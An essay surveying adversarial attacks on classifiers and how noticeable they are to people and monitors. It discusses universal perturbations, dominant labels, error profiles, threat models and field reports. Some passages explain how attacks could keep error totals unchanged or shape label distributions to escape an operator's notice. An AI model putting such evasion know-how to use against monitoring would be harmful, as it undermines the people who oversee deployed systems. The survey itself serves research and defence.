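# How noticeable adversarial attacks on classifiers are: perturbed inputs and patterns of error

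## What an observer can see when a classifier is attacked

A classifier is a program that gives an input, such as a photograph, a sound recording or a piece of text, one label from a fixed list. Most image classifiers today are deep neural networks, which learn from labelled examples. An adversarial attack alters an input so that the classifier mislabels it, though a person would usually still label it correctly. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classes this as "evasion" and lists early cases against spam filters from 2004. Researchers have since attacked image, speech, video and malware classifiers in the same way.

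People can notice an adversarial attack from the altered inputs or from the classifier's mistakes. An altered input may look or sound wrong, and the mistakes may suddenly become too frequent or be oddly alike. An attack that is hard to notice in the inputs can still be easy to notice in the mistakes, and vice versa.

### The altered input

A perturbation is the change an attacker adds to an input. A digital image is a grid of brightness values from 0 to 255, and a perturbation is a grid of small positive and negative numbers added to those values. Researchers usually limit its size with a norm bound. The most common bound limits the largest single change (the ℓ∞ norm), so under a bound of 10, no brightness value changes by more than 10. Another bound limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes (the ℓ2 norm), which allows a few pixels to change a lot if the rest barely change.

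A norm bound is only a rough proxy for invisibility. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, raised the bound step by step on images of human tissue and found that the attack became both stronger and easier to see. Some attacks don't use a small bound at all. Vassilev and colleagues describe one that puts black and white stickers on road signs, where everyone on the road can see them.

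Definitions of an "adversarial example" differ slightly. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) applies the term to any input modified to cause misclassification, even if the classifier still labels it correctly, and calls an unmodified input "clean". Vassilev and colleagues reserve the term for inputs whose label the attacker can change. The difference matters for detection because a failed attempt alters the input without adding to the classifier's errors.

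The usual measure of success is the fooling rate, the share of inputs whose predicted label changes once the attacker adds the perturbation. Computing it doesn't require knowing the true labels. In an untargeted attack, any change of label counts as a success. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the wrong label in advance, and success is the share of inputs that end up with it. That share has to be compared with the share that received the label before the attack. In *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021) note that about 65% of the skin photographs in their data were already labeled "melanocytic nevus" (a common mole) before any attack, so an attack aimed at that label starts at about 65%.

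### One perturbation for everything, or one for each input

In early attacks on neural networks, the attacker computed a new perturbation for each image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, showed that a single perturbation could work on most images. They looked for one perturbation v, within the norm bound, such that k(x + v) ≠ k(x) for most images x, where k(x) is the classifier's label for x. They computed v from 10,000 training images and tested it on 50,000 others. With a bound of 10 levels, the fooling rate on those unseen images ranged from 77.8% to 93.7% across six networks. Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, note that there is no natural cutoff for what share of images counts as "most".

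Wang and colleagues compared image-specific and universal perturbations on one classifier of colorectal tissue, which was right on 97.37% of clean images. Image-specific perturbations reduced its accuracy to zero on the images they were made for. When those perturbations were applied to new images, accuracy was still 95.00%. A universal perturbation reduced accuracy on new images to 12.27%.

*CD-UAP* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2020) notes that an attacker has to compute image-specific perturbations on the spot, but can prepare a universal one beforehand and apply it with a single addition. However, an attacker who works image by image also chooses which images to leave alone. A universal perturbation may not allow that choice, because if it enters through something that affects the whole stream, every input gets it, including those the attacker had no interest in. An attacker who can reach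 inputs one at a time could still add a universal perturbation to just a few of them, and the argument that universal attacks are conspicuous implicitly assumes that this doesn't happen.

### The pattern of mistakes

Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 images of traffic signs a day, 100 for each of ten signs. It normally labels 972 correctly. When an attacker adds one universal perturbation to every image, it labels 211 correctly. These numbers are invented, but the pair of turn signs comes from *Double Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), which reports experiments on a set of 43 German signs.

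A confusion matrix shows which classes the classifier predicted when it was wrong. Each row is a true class, each column is a predicted class, and each cell counts the images with that combination. The full matrix would have ten rows and ten columns, but the version below combines seven of the signs into one class. The first number in each cell is for the clean day, and the second is for the attacked day.

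| True sign (images) | Labelled "turn right" | Labelled "turn left" | Labelled "stop" | Labelled as one of the other seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn right (100) | 97 → 8 | 1 → 2 | 0 → 84 | 2 → 6 |
| Turn left (100) | 1 → 2 | 97 → 9 | 0 → 83 | 2 → 6 |
| Stop (100) | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 98 → 99 | 2 → 1 |
| Other seven (700) | 2 → 10 | 2 → 9 | 2 → 581 | 694 → 100 |
| All images (1,000) | 100 → 20 | 100 → 20 | 100 → 847 | 700 → 113 |

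A classifier's error profile is the way its errors are distributed over the cells. Before the attack, its few errors are scattered. Afterwards, nearly all of them are in the "stop" column, because "stop" has become a dominant label, one that the classifier assigns to images from many classes. The fooling rate must be at least 76%, since 761 labels changed from right to wrong, but that rate alone doesn't show that the errors are concentrated in one column.

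The bottom row is the predicted-label distribution, the share of all predictions that each label receives. Anyone who logs the classifier's output can calculate it, but calculating the rows above it also requires knowing what the signs really were.

Suppose instead that the attacker computes a perturbation for each turn sign in the same day's images and leaves the other eight signs untouched, so that the classifier labels 97 of the right turns "turn left" and 97 of the left turns "turn right". Correct answers fall from 972 to 780, but the bottom row still has 100 in each of the three named columns and 700 in the last, exactly as on a clean day. An observer who sees only these column totals can't detect the swap, though it would be obvious in the full matrix.

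Hirano and colleagues used universal perturbations to attack classifiers that sort chest X-rays into "normal" and "pneumonia", with 270 test images of each kind. One network, VGG16, had a fooling rate (the share of images whose label changed) of only 49.8%, because it labeled most of the images "pneumonia", and half of them had that label already. Another, Inception V3, had a fooling rate of 81.7%, because it misclassified both kinds. With that many labels changing in both directions, neither label can have ended up with much more than two-thirds of the images. The attack with the higher fooling rate would therefore have changed the total for each label less. This is a small example with two classes, but it shows that a stronger attack need not produce more noticeable errors.

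### Four observers

How noticeable an attack is therefore depends on what the observer, a person or a program, has access to. In most cases in the literature, the observer is in one of four positions.

One observer is a person who sees the inputs but not the labels, such as an engineer looking through camera images. Most definitions of an adversarial attack are written with this observer in mind. Benz and colleagues report that humans can still identify their altered images as the original class, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call their perturbations "quasi-imperceptible". Both papers support these claims with sample images, which are weaker evidence than a test with viewers. This evidence also conflates recognising what an image shows with failing to notice that it has been altered. When Park and colleagues magnified universal perturbations aimed at a class such as "bird", they found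 recognisable pieces of birds, while image-specific perturbations stayed unintelligible. A person viewing the inputs, however, sees the perturbation only faintly, on top of a photograph.

A user who sees a single input and its label can catch an ordinary adversarial attack, as *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples* (Vadillo, Santana and Lozano, 2021) explains. Let f(x) be the classifier's label, h(x) the label a person would give, and y the true label. The attack aims for f(x) ≠ h(x) = y, so when it succeeds, the classifier disagrees with a competent person. The consequences depend on whether that person can still act. In the paper's example, an adversarial traffic sign has a dramatic effect only if the driver fails to take control promptly.

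This safeguard assumes that the user knows the answer. It can help a driver who recognizes a right-turn arrow, but not a patient who can't interpret a retinal scan. Even experts can be wrong, and Vadillo and colleagues describe an attack that exploits their mistakes, which they call human error confirmation. When a doctor misreads a scan that the classifier would have read correctly, the attacker changes the classifier's answer to match the doctor's. Because the two answers agree, the doctor has little reason to suspect an attack.

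An operator typically sees only running totals of the classifier's labels, not the images or their correct labels. In the ten-sign example, the operator would notice the universal attack within the day, as "stop" rises from 10% of all labels to about 85%, but could not detect the swap from these totals. An attacker might plan for an operator who watches them. *Extending Adversarial Attacks to Produce Adversarial Class Probability Distributions* (2020) presents a framework for extending any targeted attack so that the classifier's wrong answers also follow a label distribution the attacker chooses, and includes experiments with a speech command classifier.

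The remaining observer is an automatic detector, a program that tests each input for signs of tampering. It works with exact pixel values, so a change too faint for the eye may still be measurable. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues expected universal perturbations to be relatively difficult to detect because such small changes do not much affect the data distribution. They made this remark in their introduction, but their main experiments measured fooling rates rather than detectability.

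The medical study by Hirano and colleagues shows most clearly that whether an attack is noticed depends on what the observer checks. They judged their universal perturbation for skin photographs, at 4% of the size of an average image (in the ℓ2 norm), to be almost imperceptible. Its fooling rate on Inception V3 was 92.2%, against 14.1% for random noise of equal size. The classifier then labelled most of the photographs as actinic keratosis or dermatofibroma, which together made up 137 of the 3,015 test images, under 5%. Somebody checking the photographs would probably have passed them all, but somebody reading a clinic's weekly totals would have seen far too many diagnoses of these two uncommon conditions.

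Benz and colleagues write that universal attacks on all classes make it "obvious to an observer that a system is under attack", and Zhang and colleagues describe the result as "obvious network misbehavior". This was one reason both groups designed universal perturbations that spare most classes. *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) repeats the point, referring to users. The claim is plausible for an operator who sees totals, or for a user who sees one wrong answer after another, but it is false for a person who sees only the inputs if the perturbation is faint enough. Benz and colleagues argue for the claim but don't test it with observers; their experiments measure how many images change to the chosen label.

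### Hits and false alarms

Noticing attacks is also a matter of degree, because every observer sometimes sees an attack where there is none. A detector typically computes a suspicion score for each input and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. The hit rate is the share of attacked inputs it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean inputs it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. A detector that flags everything has a perfect hit rate but is useless, so a hit rate is hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate. Vassilev and colleagues note that anomaly detection in cybersecurity needs very low rates of both misses and false alarms, which they consider one of the difficulties of using machine learning for this task.

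The trade-off is quite different for image-specific and universal perturbations. If the traffic-sign system has a detector that catches 95% of perturbed images of either kind and falsely flags 1% of clean ones, it raises about ten alarms per 1,000 images on a day without attacks. If an attacker alters one image, the detector will very probably flag it, but the operator then has about eleven alarms to check, only one of them real, and that number is not unusual. If the attacker adds a universal perturbation to all 1,000 images, the detector raises about 950 alarms, and the operator can tell that something is wrong without examining any of them.

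The same two rates can measure how well people detect attacks, both on single inputs and over whole periods of time. An operator might decide to investigate whenever one sign accounts for more than 15% of a day's labels. A hit is an attacked day that triggers this rule, and a false alarm is a clean day that triggers it, perhaps because the cars were in a town with many stop signs. The universal attack in the table would easily trigger the rule. No threshold would reveal the swap of the two turn signs, because it leaves the totals the same as on a clean day.

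## Whether attackers need to go unnoticed: threat models and field reports

An attacker has a reason to avoid raising an alarm only if the alarm would hurt them. Many papers on adversarial attacks assume it would, so they require the perturbation to be faint. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) questioned this assumption in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They looked for real products and services that somebody might want to fool, and asked what each attacker would have to hide and from whom.

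### What the attacker must keep intact

Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five constraints on what an attacker can submit to a classifier.

| Constraint | What the attacker can submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | An input they did not choose, with changes that no person can detect | No convincing case |
| Content-preserving perturbation | An input they did not choose, with any changes that leave its content intact | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
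| Non-suspicious input | Anything that a person would take for a real input | Getting past a face-recognition camera while guards look on |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a certain payload | Spam, or malware that still works |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

Which constraint applies depends largely on the people around the classifier. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally has to get it past an automatic filter, but viewers will accept a cropped picture or a recording of a television as long as they can follow the fight. In the face-recognition case, the attackers belong to a group banned from an area, and guards watch for odd behaviour and covered faces. A disguise works if it looks like a real face, even if it doesn't resemble the wearer's own, because the guards don't know what the wearer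 looks like. If there are no guards, the attackers can wear whatever fools the camera.

In another example, the classifier's output can expose an attack that nobody would notice in the input. An attacker hides a command to a voice assistant, such as an order to switch off a security system, inside a voicemail or a television advertisement. If the assistant confirms the order aloud, it will alert anyone in the room. Hiding the command is therefore only worthwhile if somebody is listening and the device stays silent, and Gilmer and colleagues warn that real assistants might not stay silent.

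Gilmer and colleagues found no compelling case in which the attacker needed a perturbation that people couldn't tell from the original. They grant that a less visible attack is easier to deny and can go on for longer before somebody discovers it. An attacker may still attack without these advantages. Gilmer and colleagues were writing about altered inputs, but how deniable an attack is and how long it lasts also depend on the classifier's errors. If a payment classifier's errors all favour one account, its owner will struggle to blame coincidence. An attack on a traffic-sign classifier may end as soon as somebody notices that it labels every sign a stop sign, however faint the perturbation.

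This was an unsuccessful search by five people in 2018, who called their own examples sketches, so it can't show that no such case exists. Their argument is more convincing for the examples that other researchers had used to justify faint perturbations. An attacker who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over or put a bag over it. Altering a licence plate so that a traffic camera misreads it achieves little, because the misreading only leads a person to review the photograph. Altering a cheque so that a machine reads a larger sum has a similar weakness, since the bank will reverse the payment sooner if a teller finds that the image doesn't match the transaction. With the plate and the cheque, a person later compares the classifier's answer with the truth and can find the error however faint the perturbation is.

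The least conspicuous attack that Gilmer and colleagues describe involves no perturbation. In this "test set attack", the attacker submits ordinary inputs until the classifier gets one wrong. The invented traffic-sign classifier, which mislabels 28 of 1,000 clean signs, would make about three errors on 100 ordinary pictures. Nobody could find anything wrong with these inputs, and the classifier makes the same kind of errors every day. However, this attack only suits someone who can wait and doesn't mind which error comes up. At the other extreme, they drew a plainly visible line across images of handwritten digits and needed a median of six queries to fool a classifier that other researchers had trained to resist small perturbations.

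### When a wrong label looks plausible

Some systems give an explanation with each label, such as a map that highlights the most important parts of an image, a set of similar examples, or a simple rule. The explanation may help a person notice that a label is wrong. Vadillo and colleagues work out what an attacker has to do when a person can check the input, the label and the explanation against one another.

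Suppose a classifier of skin photographs labels a harmless mole "melanoma". If its explanation points to a dark, uneven edge, which fits the wrong label, Vadillo and colleagues expect the person's confidence to increase, because the classifier appears to have a reason for its answer. If the explanation points to features typical of a harmless mole, a doctor would agree with it, but it contradicts the label. The attacker can avoid this contradiction only with an explanation ambiguous enough to fit both the label and the mole. If the explanation points to a third condition, it fits neither the label nor the photograph. Vadillo and colleagues consider this mismatch the hardest to produce without anyone noticing.

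An attacker can also leave the label alone and change only the explanation. In one example, a classifier correctly rejects a loan application but gives the wrong reason, so the applicant can't correct the real deficiency. Because the label is right, the confusion matrix contains no error, and an operator who only counts labels can't detect the attack.

Which labels and explanations a person will accept depends on what they know. A user with no expertise will accept almost anything, and so will one who can't know the criteria, as with many bank decisions. Someone with moderate expertise may be unable to diagnose skin cancer but know that dark spots matter, so the explanation has to point to one. An expert will notice a wrong label unless the input is ambiguous, such as a photograph of two objects in which the label and the explanation both fit the less prominent one.

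Someone with partial knowledge, who can tell reptiles from other animals but not one species of reptile from another, will accept the wrong species name for a lizard but reject a label such as "horse". Two error profiles with the same number of errors can therefore differ a lot in how many a given person would question. Sometimes nobody has time to question any of them. Vadillo and colleagues give self-driving cars and large-scale content filtering as examples where explanations don't help in practice, so the attacker only has to produce a wrong label.

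This framework is an analysis, not an experiment, and Vadillo and colleagues acknowledge that expertise is difficult to quantify. It suggests that universal perturbations have a disadvantage that has little to do with how many images they affect. If the perturbed images mostly receive one label, that label can't be a plausible mistake for every class. "Stop" might be a believable misreading of another red sign, but not of a blue arrow. An attacker who perturbs each image separately could, in principle, choose a plausible wrong label each time.

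### The argument that errors on every class raise suspicion

The designers of class-selective attacks reason that a universal perturbation reveals the attack by causing errors on every class. Zhang and colleagues introduce this with "We argue" rather than presenting it as a finding. Their 2021 survey adds that a system under a class-selective attack misbehaves only on inputs from a chosen class. *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (2023) repeats the same reasoning when it describes the attack by Benz and colleagues.

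Zhang, Benz and the same two co-authors designed both of these class-selective attacks and measured the stealth of each without an observer. Zhang and colleagues score an attack by how far accuracy falls on the chosen classes minus how far it falls on the classes the attacker wants to spare. An attack that lowers accuracy by 80 percentage points on the chosen classes and 20 on the others scores 60, the same as one that lowers it by 60 points on the chosen classes and leaves the others unaffected. Yet someone who never encounters the chosen classes could notice only the first attack. Benz and colleagues count how many images from the spared classes get the attacker's chosen wrong label. They don't count images from those classes that get some other wrong label, though a user might well notice those errors.

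For the argument to work, four things have to be true:

- The observer knows the right answers, or at least what answers to expect.
- The observer sees enough cases to tell a pattern from bad luck.
- The observer puts the pattern down to an attack and not to an ordinary fault.
- The attacker loses something when this happens.

A driver usually knows the right answer and an operator at least knows the usual totals, but a person who submits a file to a malware classifier typically knows neither. Sometimes someone learns the right answer only later, as when a bank teller examines a cheque after the payment. This reveals the errors, but the attacker has had some time to profit from them.

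The less accurate a classifier normally is, the more cases an observer needs to notice an attack. The invented sign classifier is wrong on 2.8% of clean signs and on 78.9% of signs under the universal attack. If errors are independent, the chance of three wrong answers in a row is about 49% under attack and about 1 in 46,000 otherwise, so a passenger who sees three wrong answers in a row could be fairly sure that something is wrong. One of the classifiers that Zhang and colleagues attack, which sorts small photographs into 100 classes, is wrong on about 30% of clean images. At that rate, three wrong answers in a row happen about once in 37 tries without any attack. If a thousand patients each receive one wrong diagnosis, nobody sees a pattern until somebody puts the results together.

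I think the weakest premise is the one about blame.

 

A broken camera that sends only black frames would also produce one label for every frame, since identical inputs get identical labels. A faulty software update or an unfamiliar kind of input can also cause errors on many classes. Suppose that an operator meets a hundred ordinary faults for every attack, and that a sudden dominant label is ten times as likely after an attack as after a fault. When such a label appears, a fault is still ten times as likely as an attack. These numbers are invented, but an operator who has never seen an attack has good reason to check the camera first.

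An operator who mistakes an attack for a fault doesn't necessarily help the attacker much, because the operator may still take the classifier offline, which ends the attack. The attacker then keeps one of the two advantages that Gilmer and colleagues describe, deniability, but loses the other, time. Benz and colleagues' claim that an observer would obviously recognise an attack therefore needs more support than Zhang and colleagues' claim that the classifier's behaviour would attract attention.

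### Attackers who can afford to be noticed

A saboteur who wants to make a classifier unusable may lose nothing when people notice its errors, since the attack succeeds if the operator switches the classifier off. Security researchers distinguish attacks on a system's integrity, which produce particular wrong outputs while the system otherwise works normally, from attacks on its availability, which make it too unreliable to use. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) classify evasion as an attack on integrity, but a universal perturbation that ruins the results for every class also fits their description of harm to availability.

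Some attacks work only if users notice their effects. Vadillo and colleagues describe one that leaves a loan decision unchanged but makes the explanation refer to the applicant's race or religion, so that users who notice the explanation stop trusting the system.

Other attackers need just one error, so perturbing one input is enough. A thief who has unlocked a stolen phone doesn't care whether the owner later learns how, and someone who has got into a restricted area may already have what they came for. A single error leaves no pattern in the confusion matrix, but an attacker's failed attempts may be more conspicuous than their success. Gilmer and colleagues note that a social media site might ban a user the first time they try to upload a prohibited picture.

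Going unnoticed matters most to attackers who want to repeat an attack that the operator would stop if they discovered it, such as spammers and malware writers. Gilmer and colleagues describe this as a repeated game, in which the defender can collect examples of an attack and train a new classifier on them. This favours the defender if the attacker's method stays the same. A universal perturbation is an extreme case because the attacker adds the same perturbation to every input, so an operator who identifies it once knows what was added to the rest.

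### How evasion has come to light in practice

Many published attacks use gradients, which measure how the classifier's output responds to small changes in each part of the input. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures involving AI, for evidence of what attackers actually do. They found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or from the use of gradients.

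They then asked a cybersecurity company for data from its detector of phishing websites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords and other information. In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 samples, and experts had to sort through them by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers examined a small part of the rest and found tricks that had been familiar for decades. Their project page includes screenshots of 100 "evasive" pages.

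These pages came to light because the detector gave them borderline scores and the company had a procedure for borderline cases, not because a visitor found them odd or an operator saw a run of wrong labels. A page that the detector confidently labelled harmless wouldn't have entered the sample. The 9,000 cases therefore show that simple tricks can lead a working detector to give borderline scores, but they don't show how the most successful attackers get past it.

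Apruzzese and colleagues also describe Facebook's layered system for detecting spam. The early layers aim to block attacks at scale, including those that rely on many queries, and few events reach the deep-learning classifier at the bottom. The final result combines several layers and isn't instant, so a spammer can't easily learn what the classifier decided. In such a system, the volume of an attacker's activity may attract attention before any perturbed input reaches the classifier.

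Using fewer queries can take longer. In a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors, the winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit, while the third-place team used 608 and was the first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none measured human effort. If attackers choose the working method that takes the least money and effort, as Apruzzese and colleagues assume, they will spend either on stealth only when they need it.

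Grosse and colleagues surveyed people who work with AI between April and July 2023, and 271 answered some or all of the 43 questions. Only 4.1% described a system in which outsiders could both submit inputs and access the model itself, as many published attacks require. The figure was 34.6% for systems in which outsiders could submit inputs, with or without access to the model. About 15% allowed fewer than 100 queries, and about as many set no limit. Only 4.8% allowed between 100 and 1,000, the range that eight of the eleven attacks in the researchers' comparison needed.

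Grosse and colleagues also asked participants how likely they would be to notice an attack, on a scale from 1 to 100. They couldn't use the answers, which centred on 50 with quartiles near 25 and 75, as they would if spread evenly over the scale. Practitioners may not know whether they would notice an attack, but the question may also have been too vague, since it covered every kind of attack. Grosse and colleagues call for more research on how stealth relates to human perception and to the limits of automatic detection.

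In an earlier survey by Grosse and others, some practitioners reported evasion of working systems. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the search of the incident database, which found nothing. Evasion includes much simpler tricks than the perturbations in research papers, and a company may admit in an anonymous survey what it wouldn't publish. Grosse and colleagues suggest that incidents are rare partly because few systems give attackers the access they need. Some incidents may also have gone unnoticed.

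More recent papers often repeat the 2023 conclusion. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) accepts that real attackers might try random changes instead of computing gradients, but assumes that their strategy would otherwise resemble the one in its experiments. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which concerns network intrusion detectors, cites work by Apruzzese and others to show that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients, which helps its case against resource-intensive defences. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) more cautiously reports that the researchers could not identify such an attacker. Apruzzese and colleagues ended a talk on their own 2023 paper by asking whether real attackers compute gradients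 and answering, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

The clearest evidence of real evasion comes from phishing. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues) cites analyses of real pages that evade detectors, then examines how users perceive them. But phishing pages have to deceive a person as well as a classifier, so they are a poor guide to attacks on systems that nobody watches.

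All these records over-represent attacks that somebody noticed. An attack enters an incident database only if someone sees the wrong result, recognises it as the result of an attack and makes it public. Suppose that conspicuous and quiet attacks are equally common, but half of the conspicuous ones are recorded and only one in a hundred of the quiet ones. The database would then contain fifty conspicuous attacks for every quiet one, and a reader might conclude that attackers don't care about stealth. Surveys have the same bias, because practitioners can report only the attacks they know about.

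The bias affects universal and image-specific attacks differently. If errors on every class are as obvious as Zhang, Benz and their colleagues believe, a universal attack on a deployed classifier should have had a fairly good chance of entering the database, so the absence of such attacks is weak evidence that they were rare when Apruzzese and colleagues searched. The absence of image-specific attacks on a few chosen inputs is much less informative, because those attacks could have succeeded without leaving anything for an operator to report.

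## Where the errors go under universal and image-specific attacks

After discovering universal perturbations, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues examined which wrong labels the images received. They used GoogLeNet, a network that sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes, and a perturbation that changed 78.9% of GoogLeNet's labels on new images. When most images of a class received the same wrong label, they drew an arrow from the class to that label. The arrows formed separate clusters, and nearly all the arrows in each cluster pointed to one label, which they called dominant. Their method had searched for any change of label, without favoring particular wrong labels.

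A universal perturbation can make a classifier give most images the same label. *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black-box Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) describes one that changed 97.4% of the labels given by a network called VGG16. With the perturbation added, VGG16 labelled 90.1% of all the photographs "brain coral", whereas each label's normal share is about 0.1%.

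*FG-UAP* (2022) gives the same kind of count for nine networks, six of which appear below. The two DeiT networks are transformers, a newer design than the convolutional networks in the other rows.

| Network | Fooling rate | Share of the largest label | Share of the five largest labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 98% | 35% | 61% |
| ResNet50 | 96% | 51% | 92% |
| GoogLeNet | 92% | 82% | 84% |
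| VGG16 | 98% | 93% | 96% |
| DeiT-S | 83% | 64% | 74% |
| DeiT-B | 86% | 79% | 81% |

AlexNet and VGG16 have almost the same fooling rate, but the most common predicted label accounts for 35% of the images on one and 93% on the other. An operator who knew how often each label normally appears would probably notice either attack, since even 35% is about 350 times the usual share.

Some of this concentration comes from the design of the attack. The FG-UAP attack makes the network's internal features similar for different images. In *Dominant Patterns*, Ye, Qin and colleagues (2021) tried to make the perturbation alone decide the label, and one label covered 74% to 93% of images across four networks. The "brain coral" result is better evidence that a dominant label can emerge when the attack doesn't aim for one, because that attack's objective was only to make the network's output for each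 perturbed image as different as possible from its output for the clean one.

The dominant label is hard to predict, so an operator can't pick one in advance and watch only for that. *FG-UAP* also reports brain coral on VGG16, but Ye and colleagues got "sock" when they computed their perturbation from ImageNet photographs and "church" when they used another collection. On the closely related VGG19, they got "common iguana" with both collections, while the FG-UAP attack again produced brain coral.

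An attacker can also choose the label. In a targeted version of the FG-UAP attack on VGG16, ten labels were chosen arbitrarily, and each was given to between 73% and 84% of images, compared with 94% for brain coral. An attacker could therefore pick a label that seems less odd, but fewer images would receive it, and most images would still receive the same label.

### Measuring a conspicuous profile

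The simplest measure of how conspicuous an error profile is is the largest label share, the percentage of predictions that go to the most common label. Entropy also reflects how the remaining predictions are distributed. If label i has share pᵢ, the entropy is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, measured in bits. It is zero when every input gets the same label and highest when all labels are equally common. For ten labels, the maximum is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits.

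Unlike those two measures, the Kullback-Leibler divergence compares the labels with their usual distribution. It is defined as D = Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/qᵢ), where qᵢ is label i's share on clean inputs. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as some labels become more common than usual.

Suppose the invented traffic-sign classifier makes no errors on clean inputs and receives the ten signs equally often. An attack redirects 80% of the inputs, chosen regardless of class. It can send them all to "stop" or spread them evenly over the ten labels.

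| | No attack | 80% sent to "stop" | 80% spread over ten labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest label share | 10% | 82% | 10% |
| Entropy | 3.32 bits | 1.25 bits | 3.32 bits |
| Divergence from clean labels | 0 bits | 2.07 bits | 0 bits |
| Accuracy | 100% | 28% | 28% |

In the middle column, "stop" receives the redirected 80% of inputs plus its usual tenth of the other 20%, for a total of 82%. The other nine labels keep 2% each. Accuracy is 28% rather than 20% because a tenth of the redirected inputs are stop signs. When the attack spreads the inputs evenly across the labels, a tenth of them get the right label by chance, so accuracy is again 28%, but none of the three measures detects this attack at all.

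With real data, the measures can give conflicting results. Suppose a clinic's classifier normally gives three diagnoses 65%, 30% and 5% of the time, and an attack swaps the shares of the most common and the rarest. The largest share is still 65% and the entropy hasn't changed, but the divergence is 2.22 bits. Divergence is therefore the more useful measure for a classifier with unequal classes.

Divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. In the traffic-sign example, comparing clean with attacked labels, rather than attacked with clean, gives 1.79 bits instead of 2.07. If an attack produces a label that never occurs on clean inputs, the divergence is infinite unless the analyst gives every label a small minimum share.

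*Analysis of Dominant Classes in Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Vadillo, Santana and Lozano, 2022) defines dominance by how inputs move between classes. A label attracts a class if at least a certain proportion of that class's inputs move to it. It is dominant if it receives at least a certain proportion of the inputs from all other classes or, in an alternative definition, if it attracts enough of those classes. The thresholds have to be higher than 1/(k − 1), the share each wrong label would receive if errors were spread evenly over k labels. The paper uses thresholds of at least one third. Applying these definitions requires knowing what label each input would have received without the perturbation, which an operator with only running totals doesn't know.

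The tested network sorts one-second recordings into twelve labels: ten command words, "silence" and "unknown". Ten universal perturbations were computed without specifying a wrong label. "Left" or "unknown" was dominant in nine of the ten runs, and "up" was dominant in the other.

The frequencies are shares of the misclassified recordings, which makes the labels look more dominant than they would to an operator, who sees all the predictions. The most successful perturbation had a fooling rate of 46%, and 91% of the recordings it fooled became "left". Among the recordings the network had originally classified correctly, that raises "left" from about 9% of the labels to about half, which would still be very conspicuous.

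The errors were also uneven across the true classes. The perturbations changed up to 69% of the labels in some classes but almost none in the dominant class, "left", because recordings of that word kept their label. A user who said only "left" would see almost no errors.

The labels of some images are also consistently harder to change. Zhang and colleagues computed several universal perturbations for VGG16, two of which left 1,282 and 1,307 of 50,000 photographs with their original labels. If the two groups were independent, they would have had about 34 photographs in common, but they had 1,028. These shared photographs tended to contain repetitive patterns.

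### Why one label attracts so many inputs

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues hypothesized that dominant labels occupy large regions in the space of possible images, which would make them easy to reach from most photographs. Later experiments count against this hypothesis.

Zhang and colleagues replaced the universal perturbation with random noise. The noise changed 42.7% of VGG16's labels, but only 50 of the 50,000 photographs were relabelled "brain coral". If that label filled most of the space around ordinary photographs, the noise should have produced it far more often. Vadillo and colleagues classified a million random sounds, and the network labelled every one "silence", which was never dominant in their experiments. Random sounds don't resemble speech, so this test provides little evidence about the space near real recordings. The noise test is more relevant because it started from real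 photographs.

Zhang and colleagues also computed perturbations from images of one class at a time, and found that the dominant label changed with the class. They argue that one label having a large region can't explain this, since the region stays the same whichever class the images come from. This argument is weaker, because the space could contain several large regions, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had found several dominant labels on one network.

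A different explanation is that the network responds to the perturbation as if it were an object in the picture. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, tested this with logits, the scores a network gives all the classes before it picks the highest. They computed the logits for an image alone, a perturbation alone and the two added together, then measured whether the image's logits or the perturbation's correlated more strongly with the combined input's.

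To check the method, they first added 1,000 pairs of ordinary photographs together. In 445 pairs, the network gave the combination the same label as one of the two photographs, and in 96% of these it was the photograph whose scores correlated more strongly with the combination's. They then paired a photograph with a universal perturbation aimed at the label "sea lion". The combination's scores correlated strongly with those of the perturbation and hardly at all with those of the photograph. They concluded that a universal perturbation contains features of its own and that the images "behave like noise" to it. An untargeted universal perturbation also outweighed the photograph, but less clearly.

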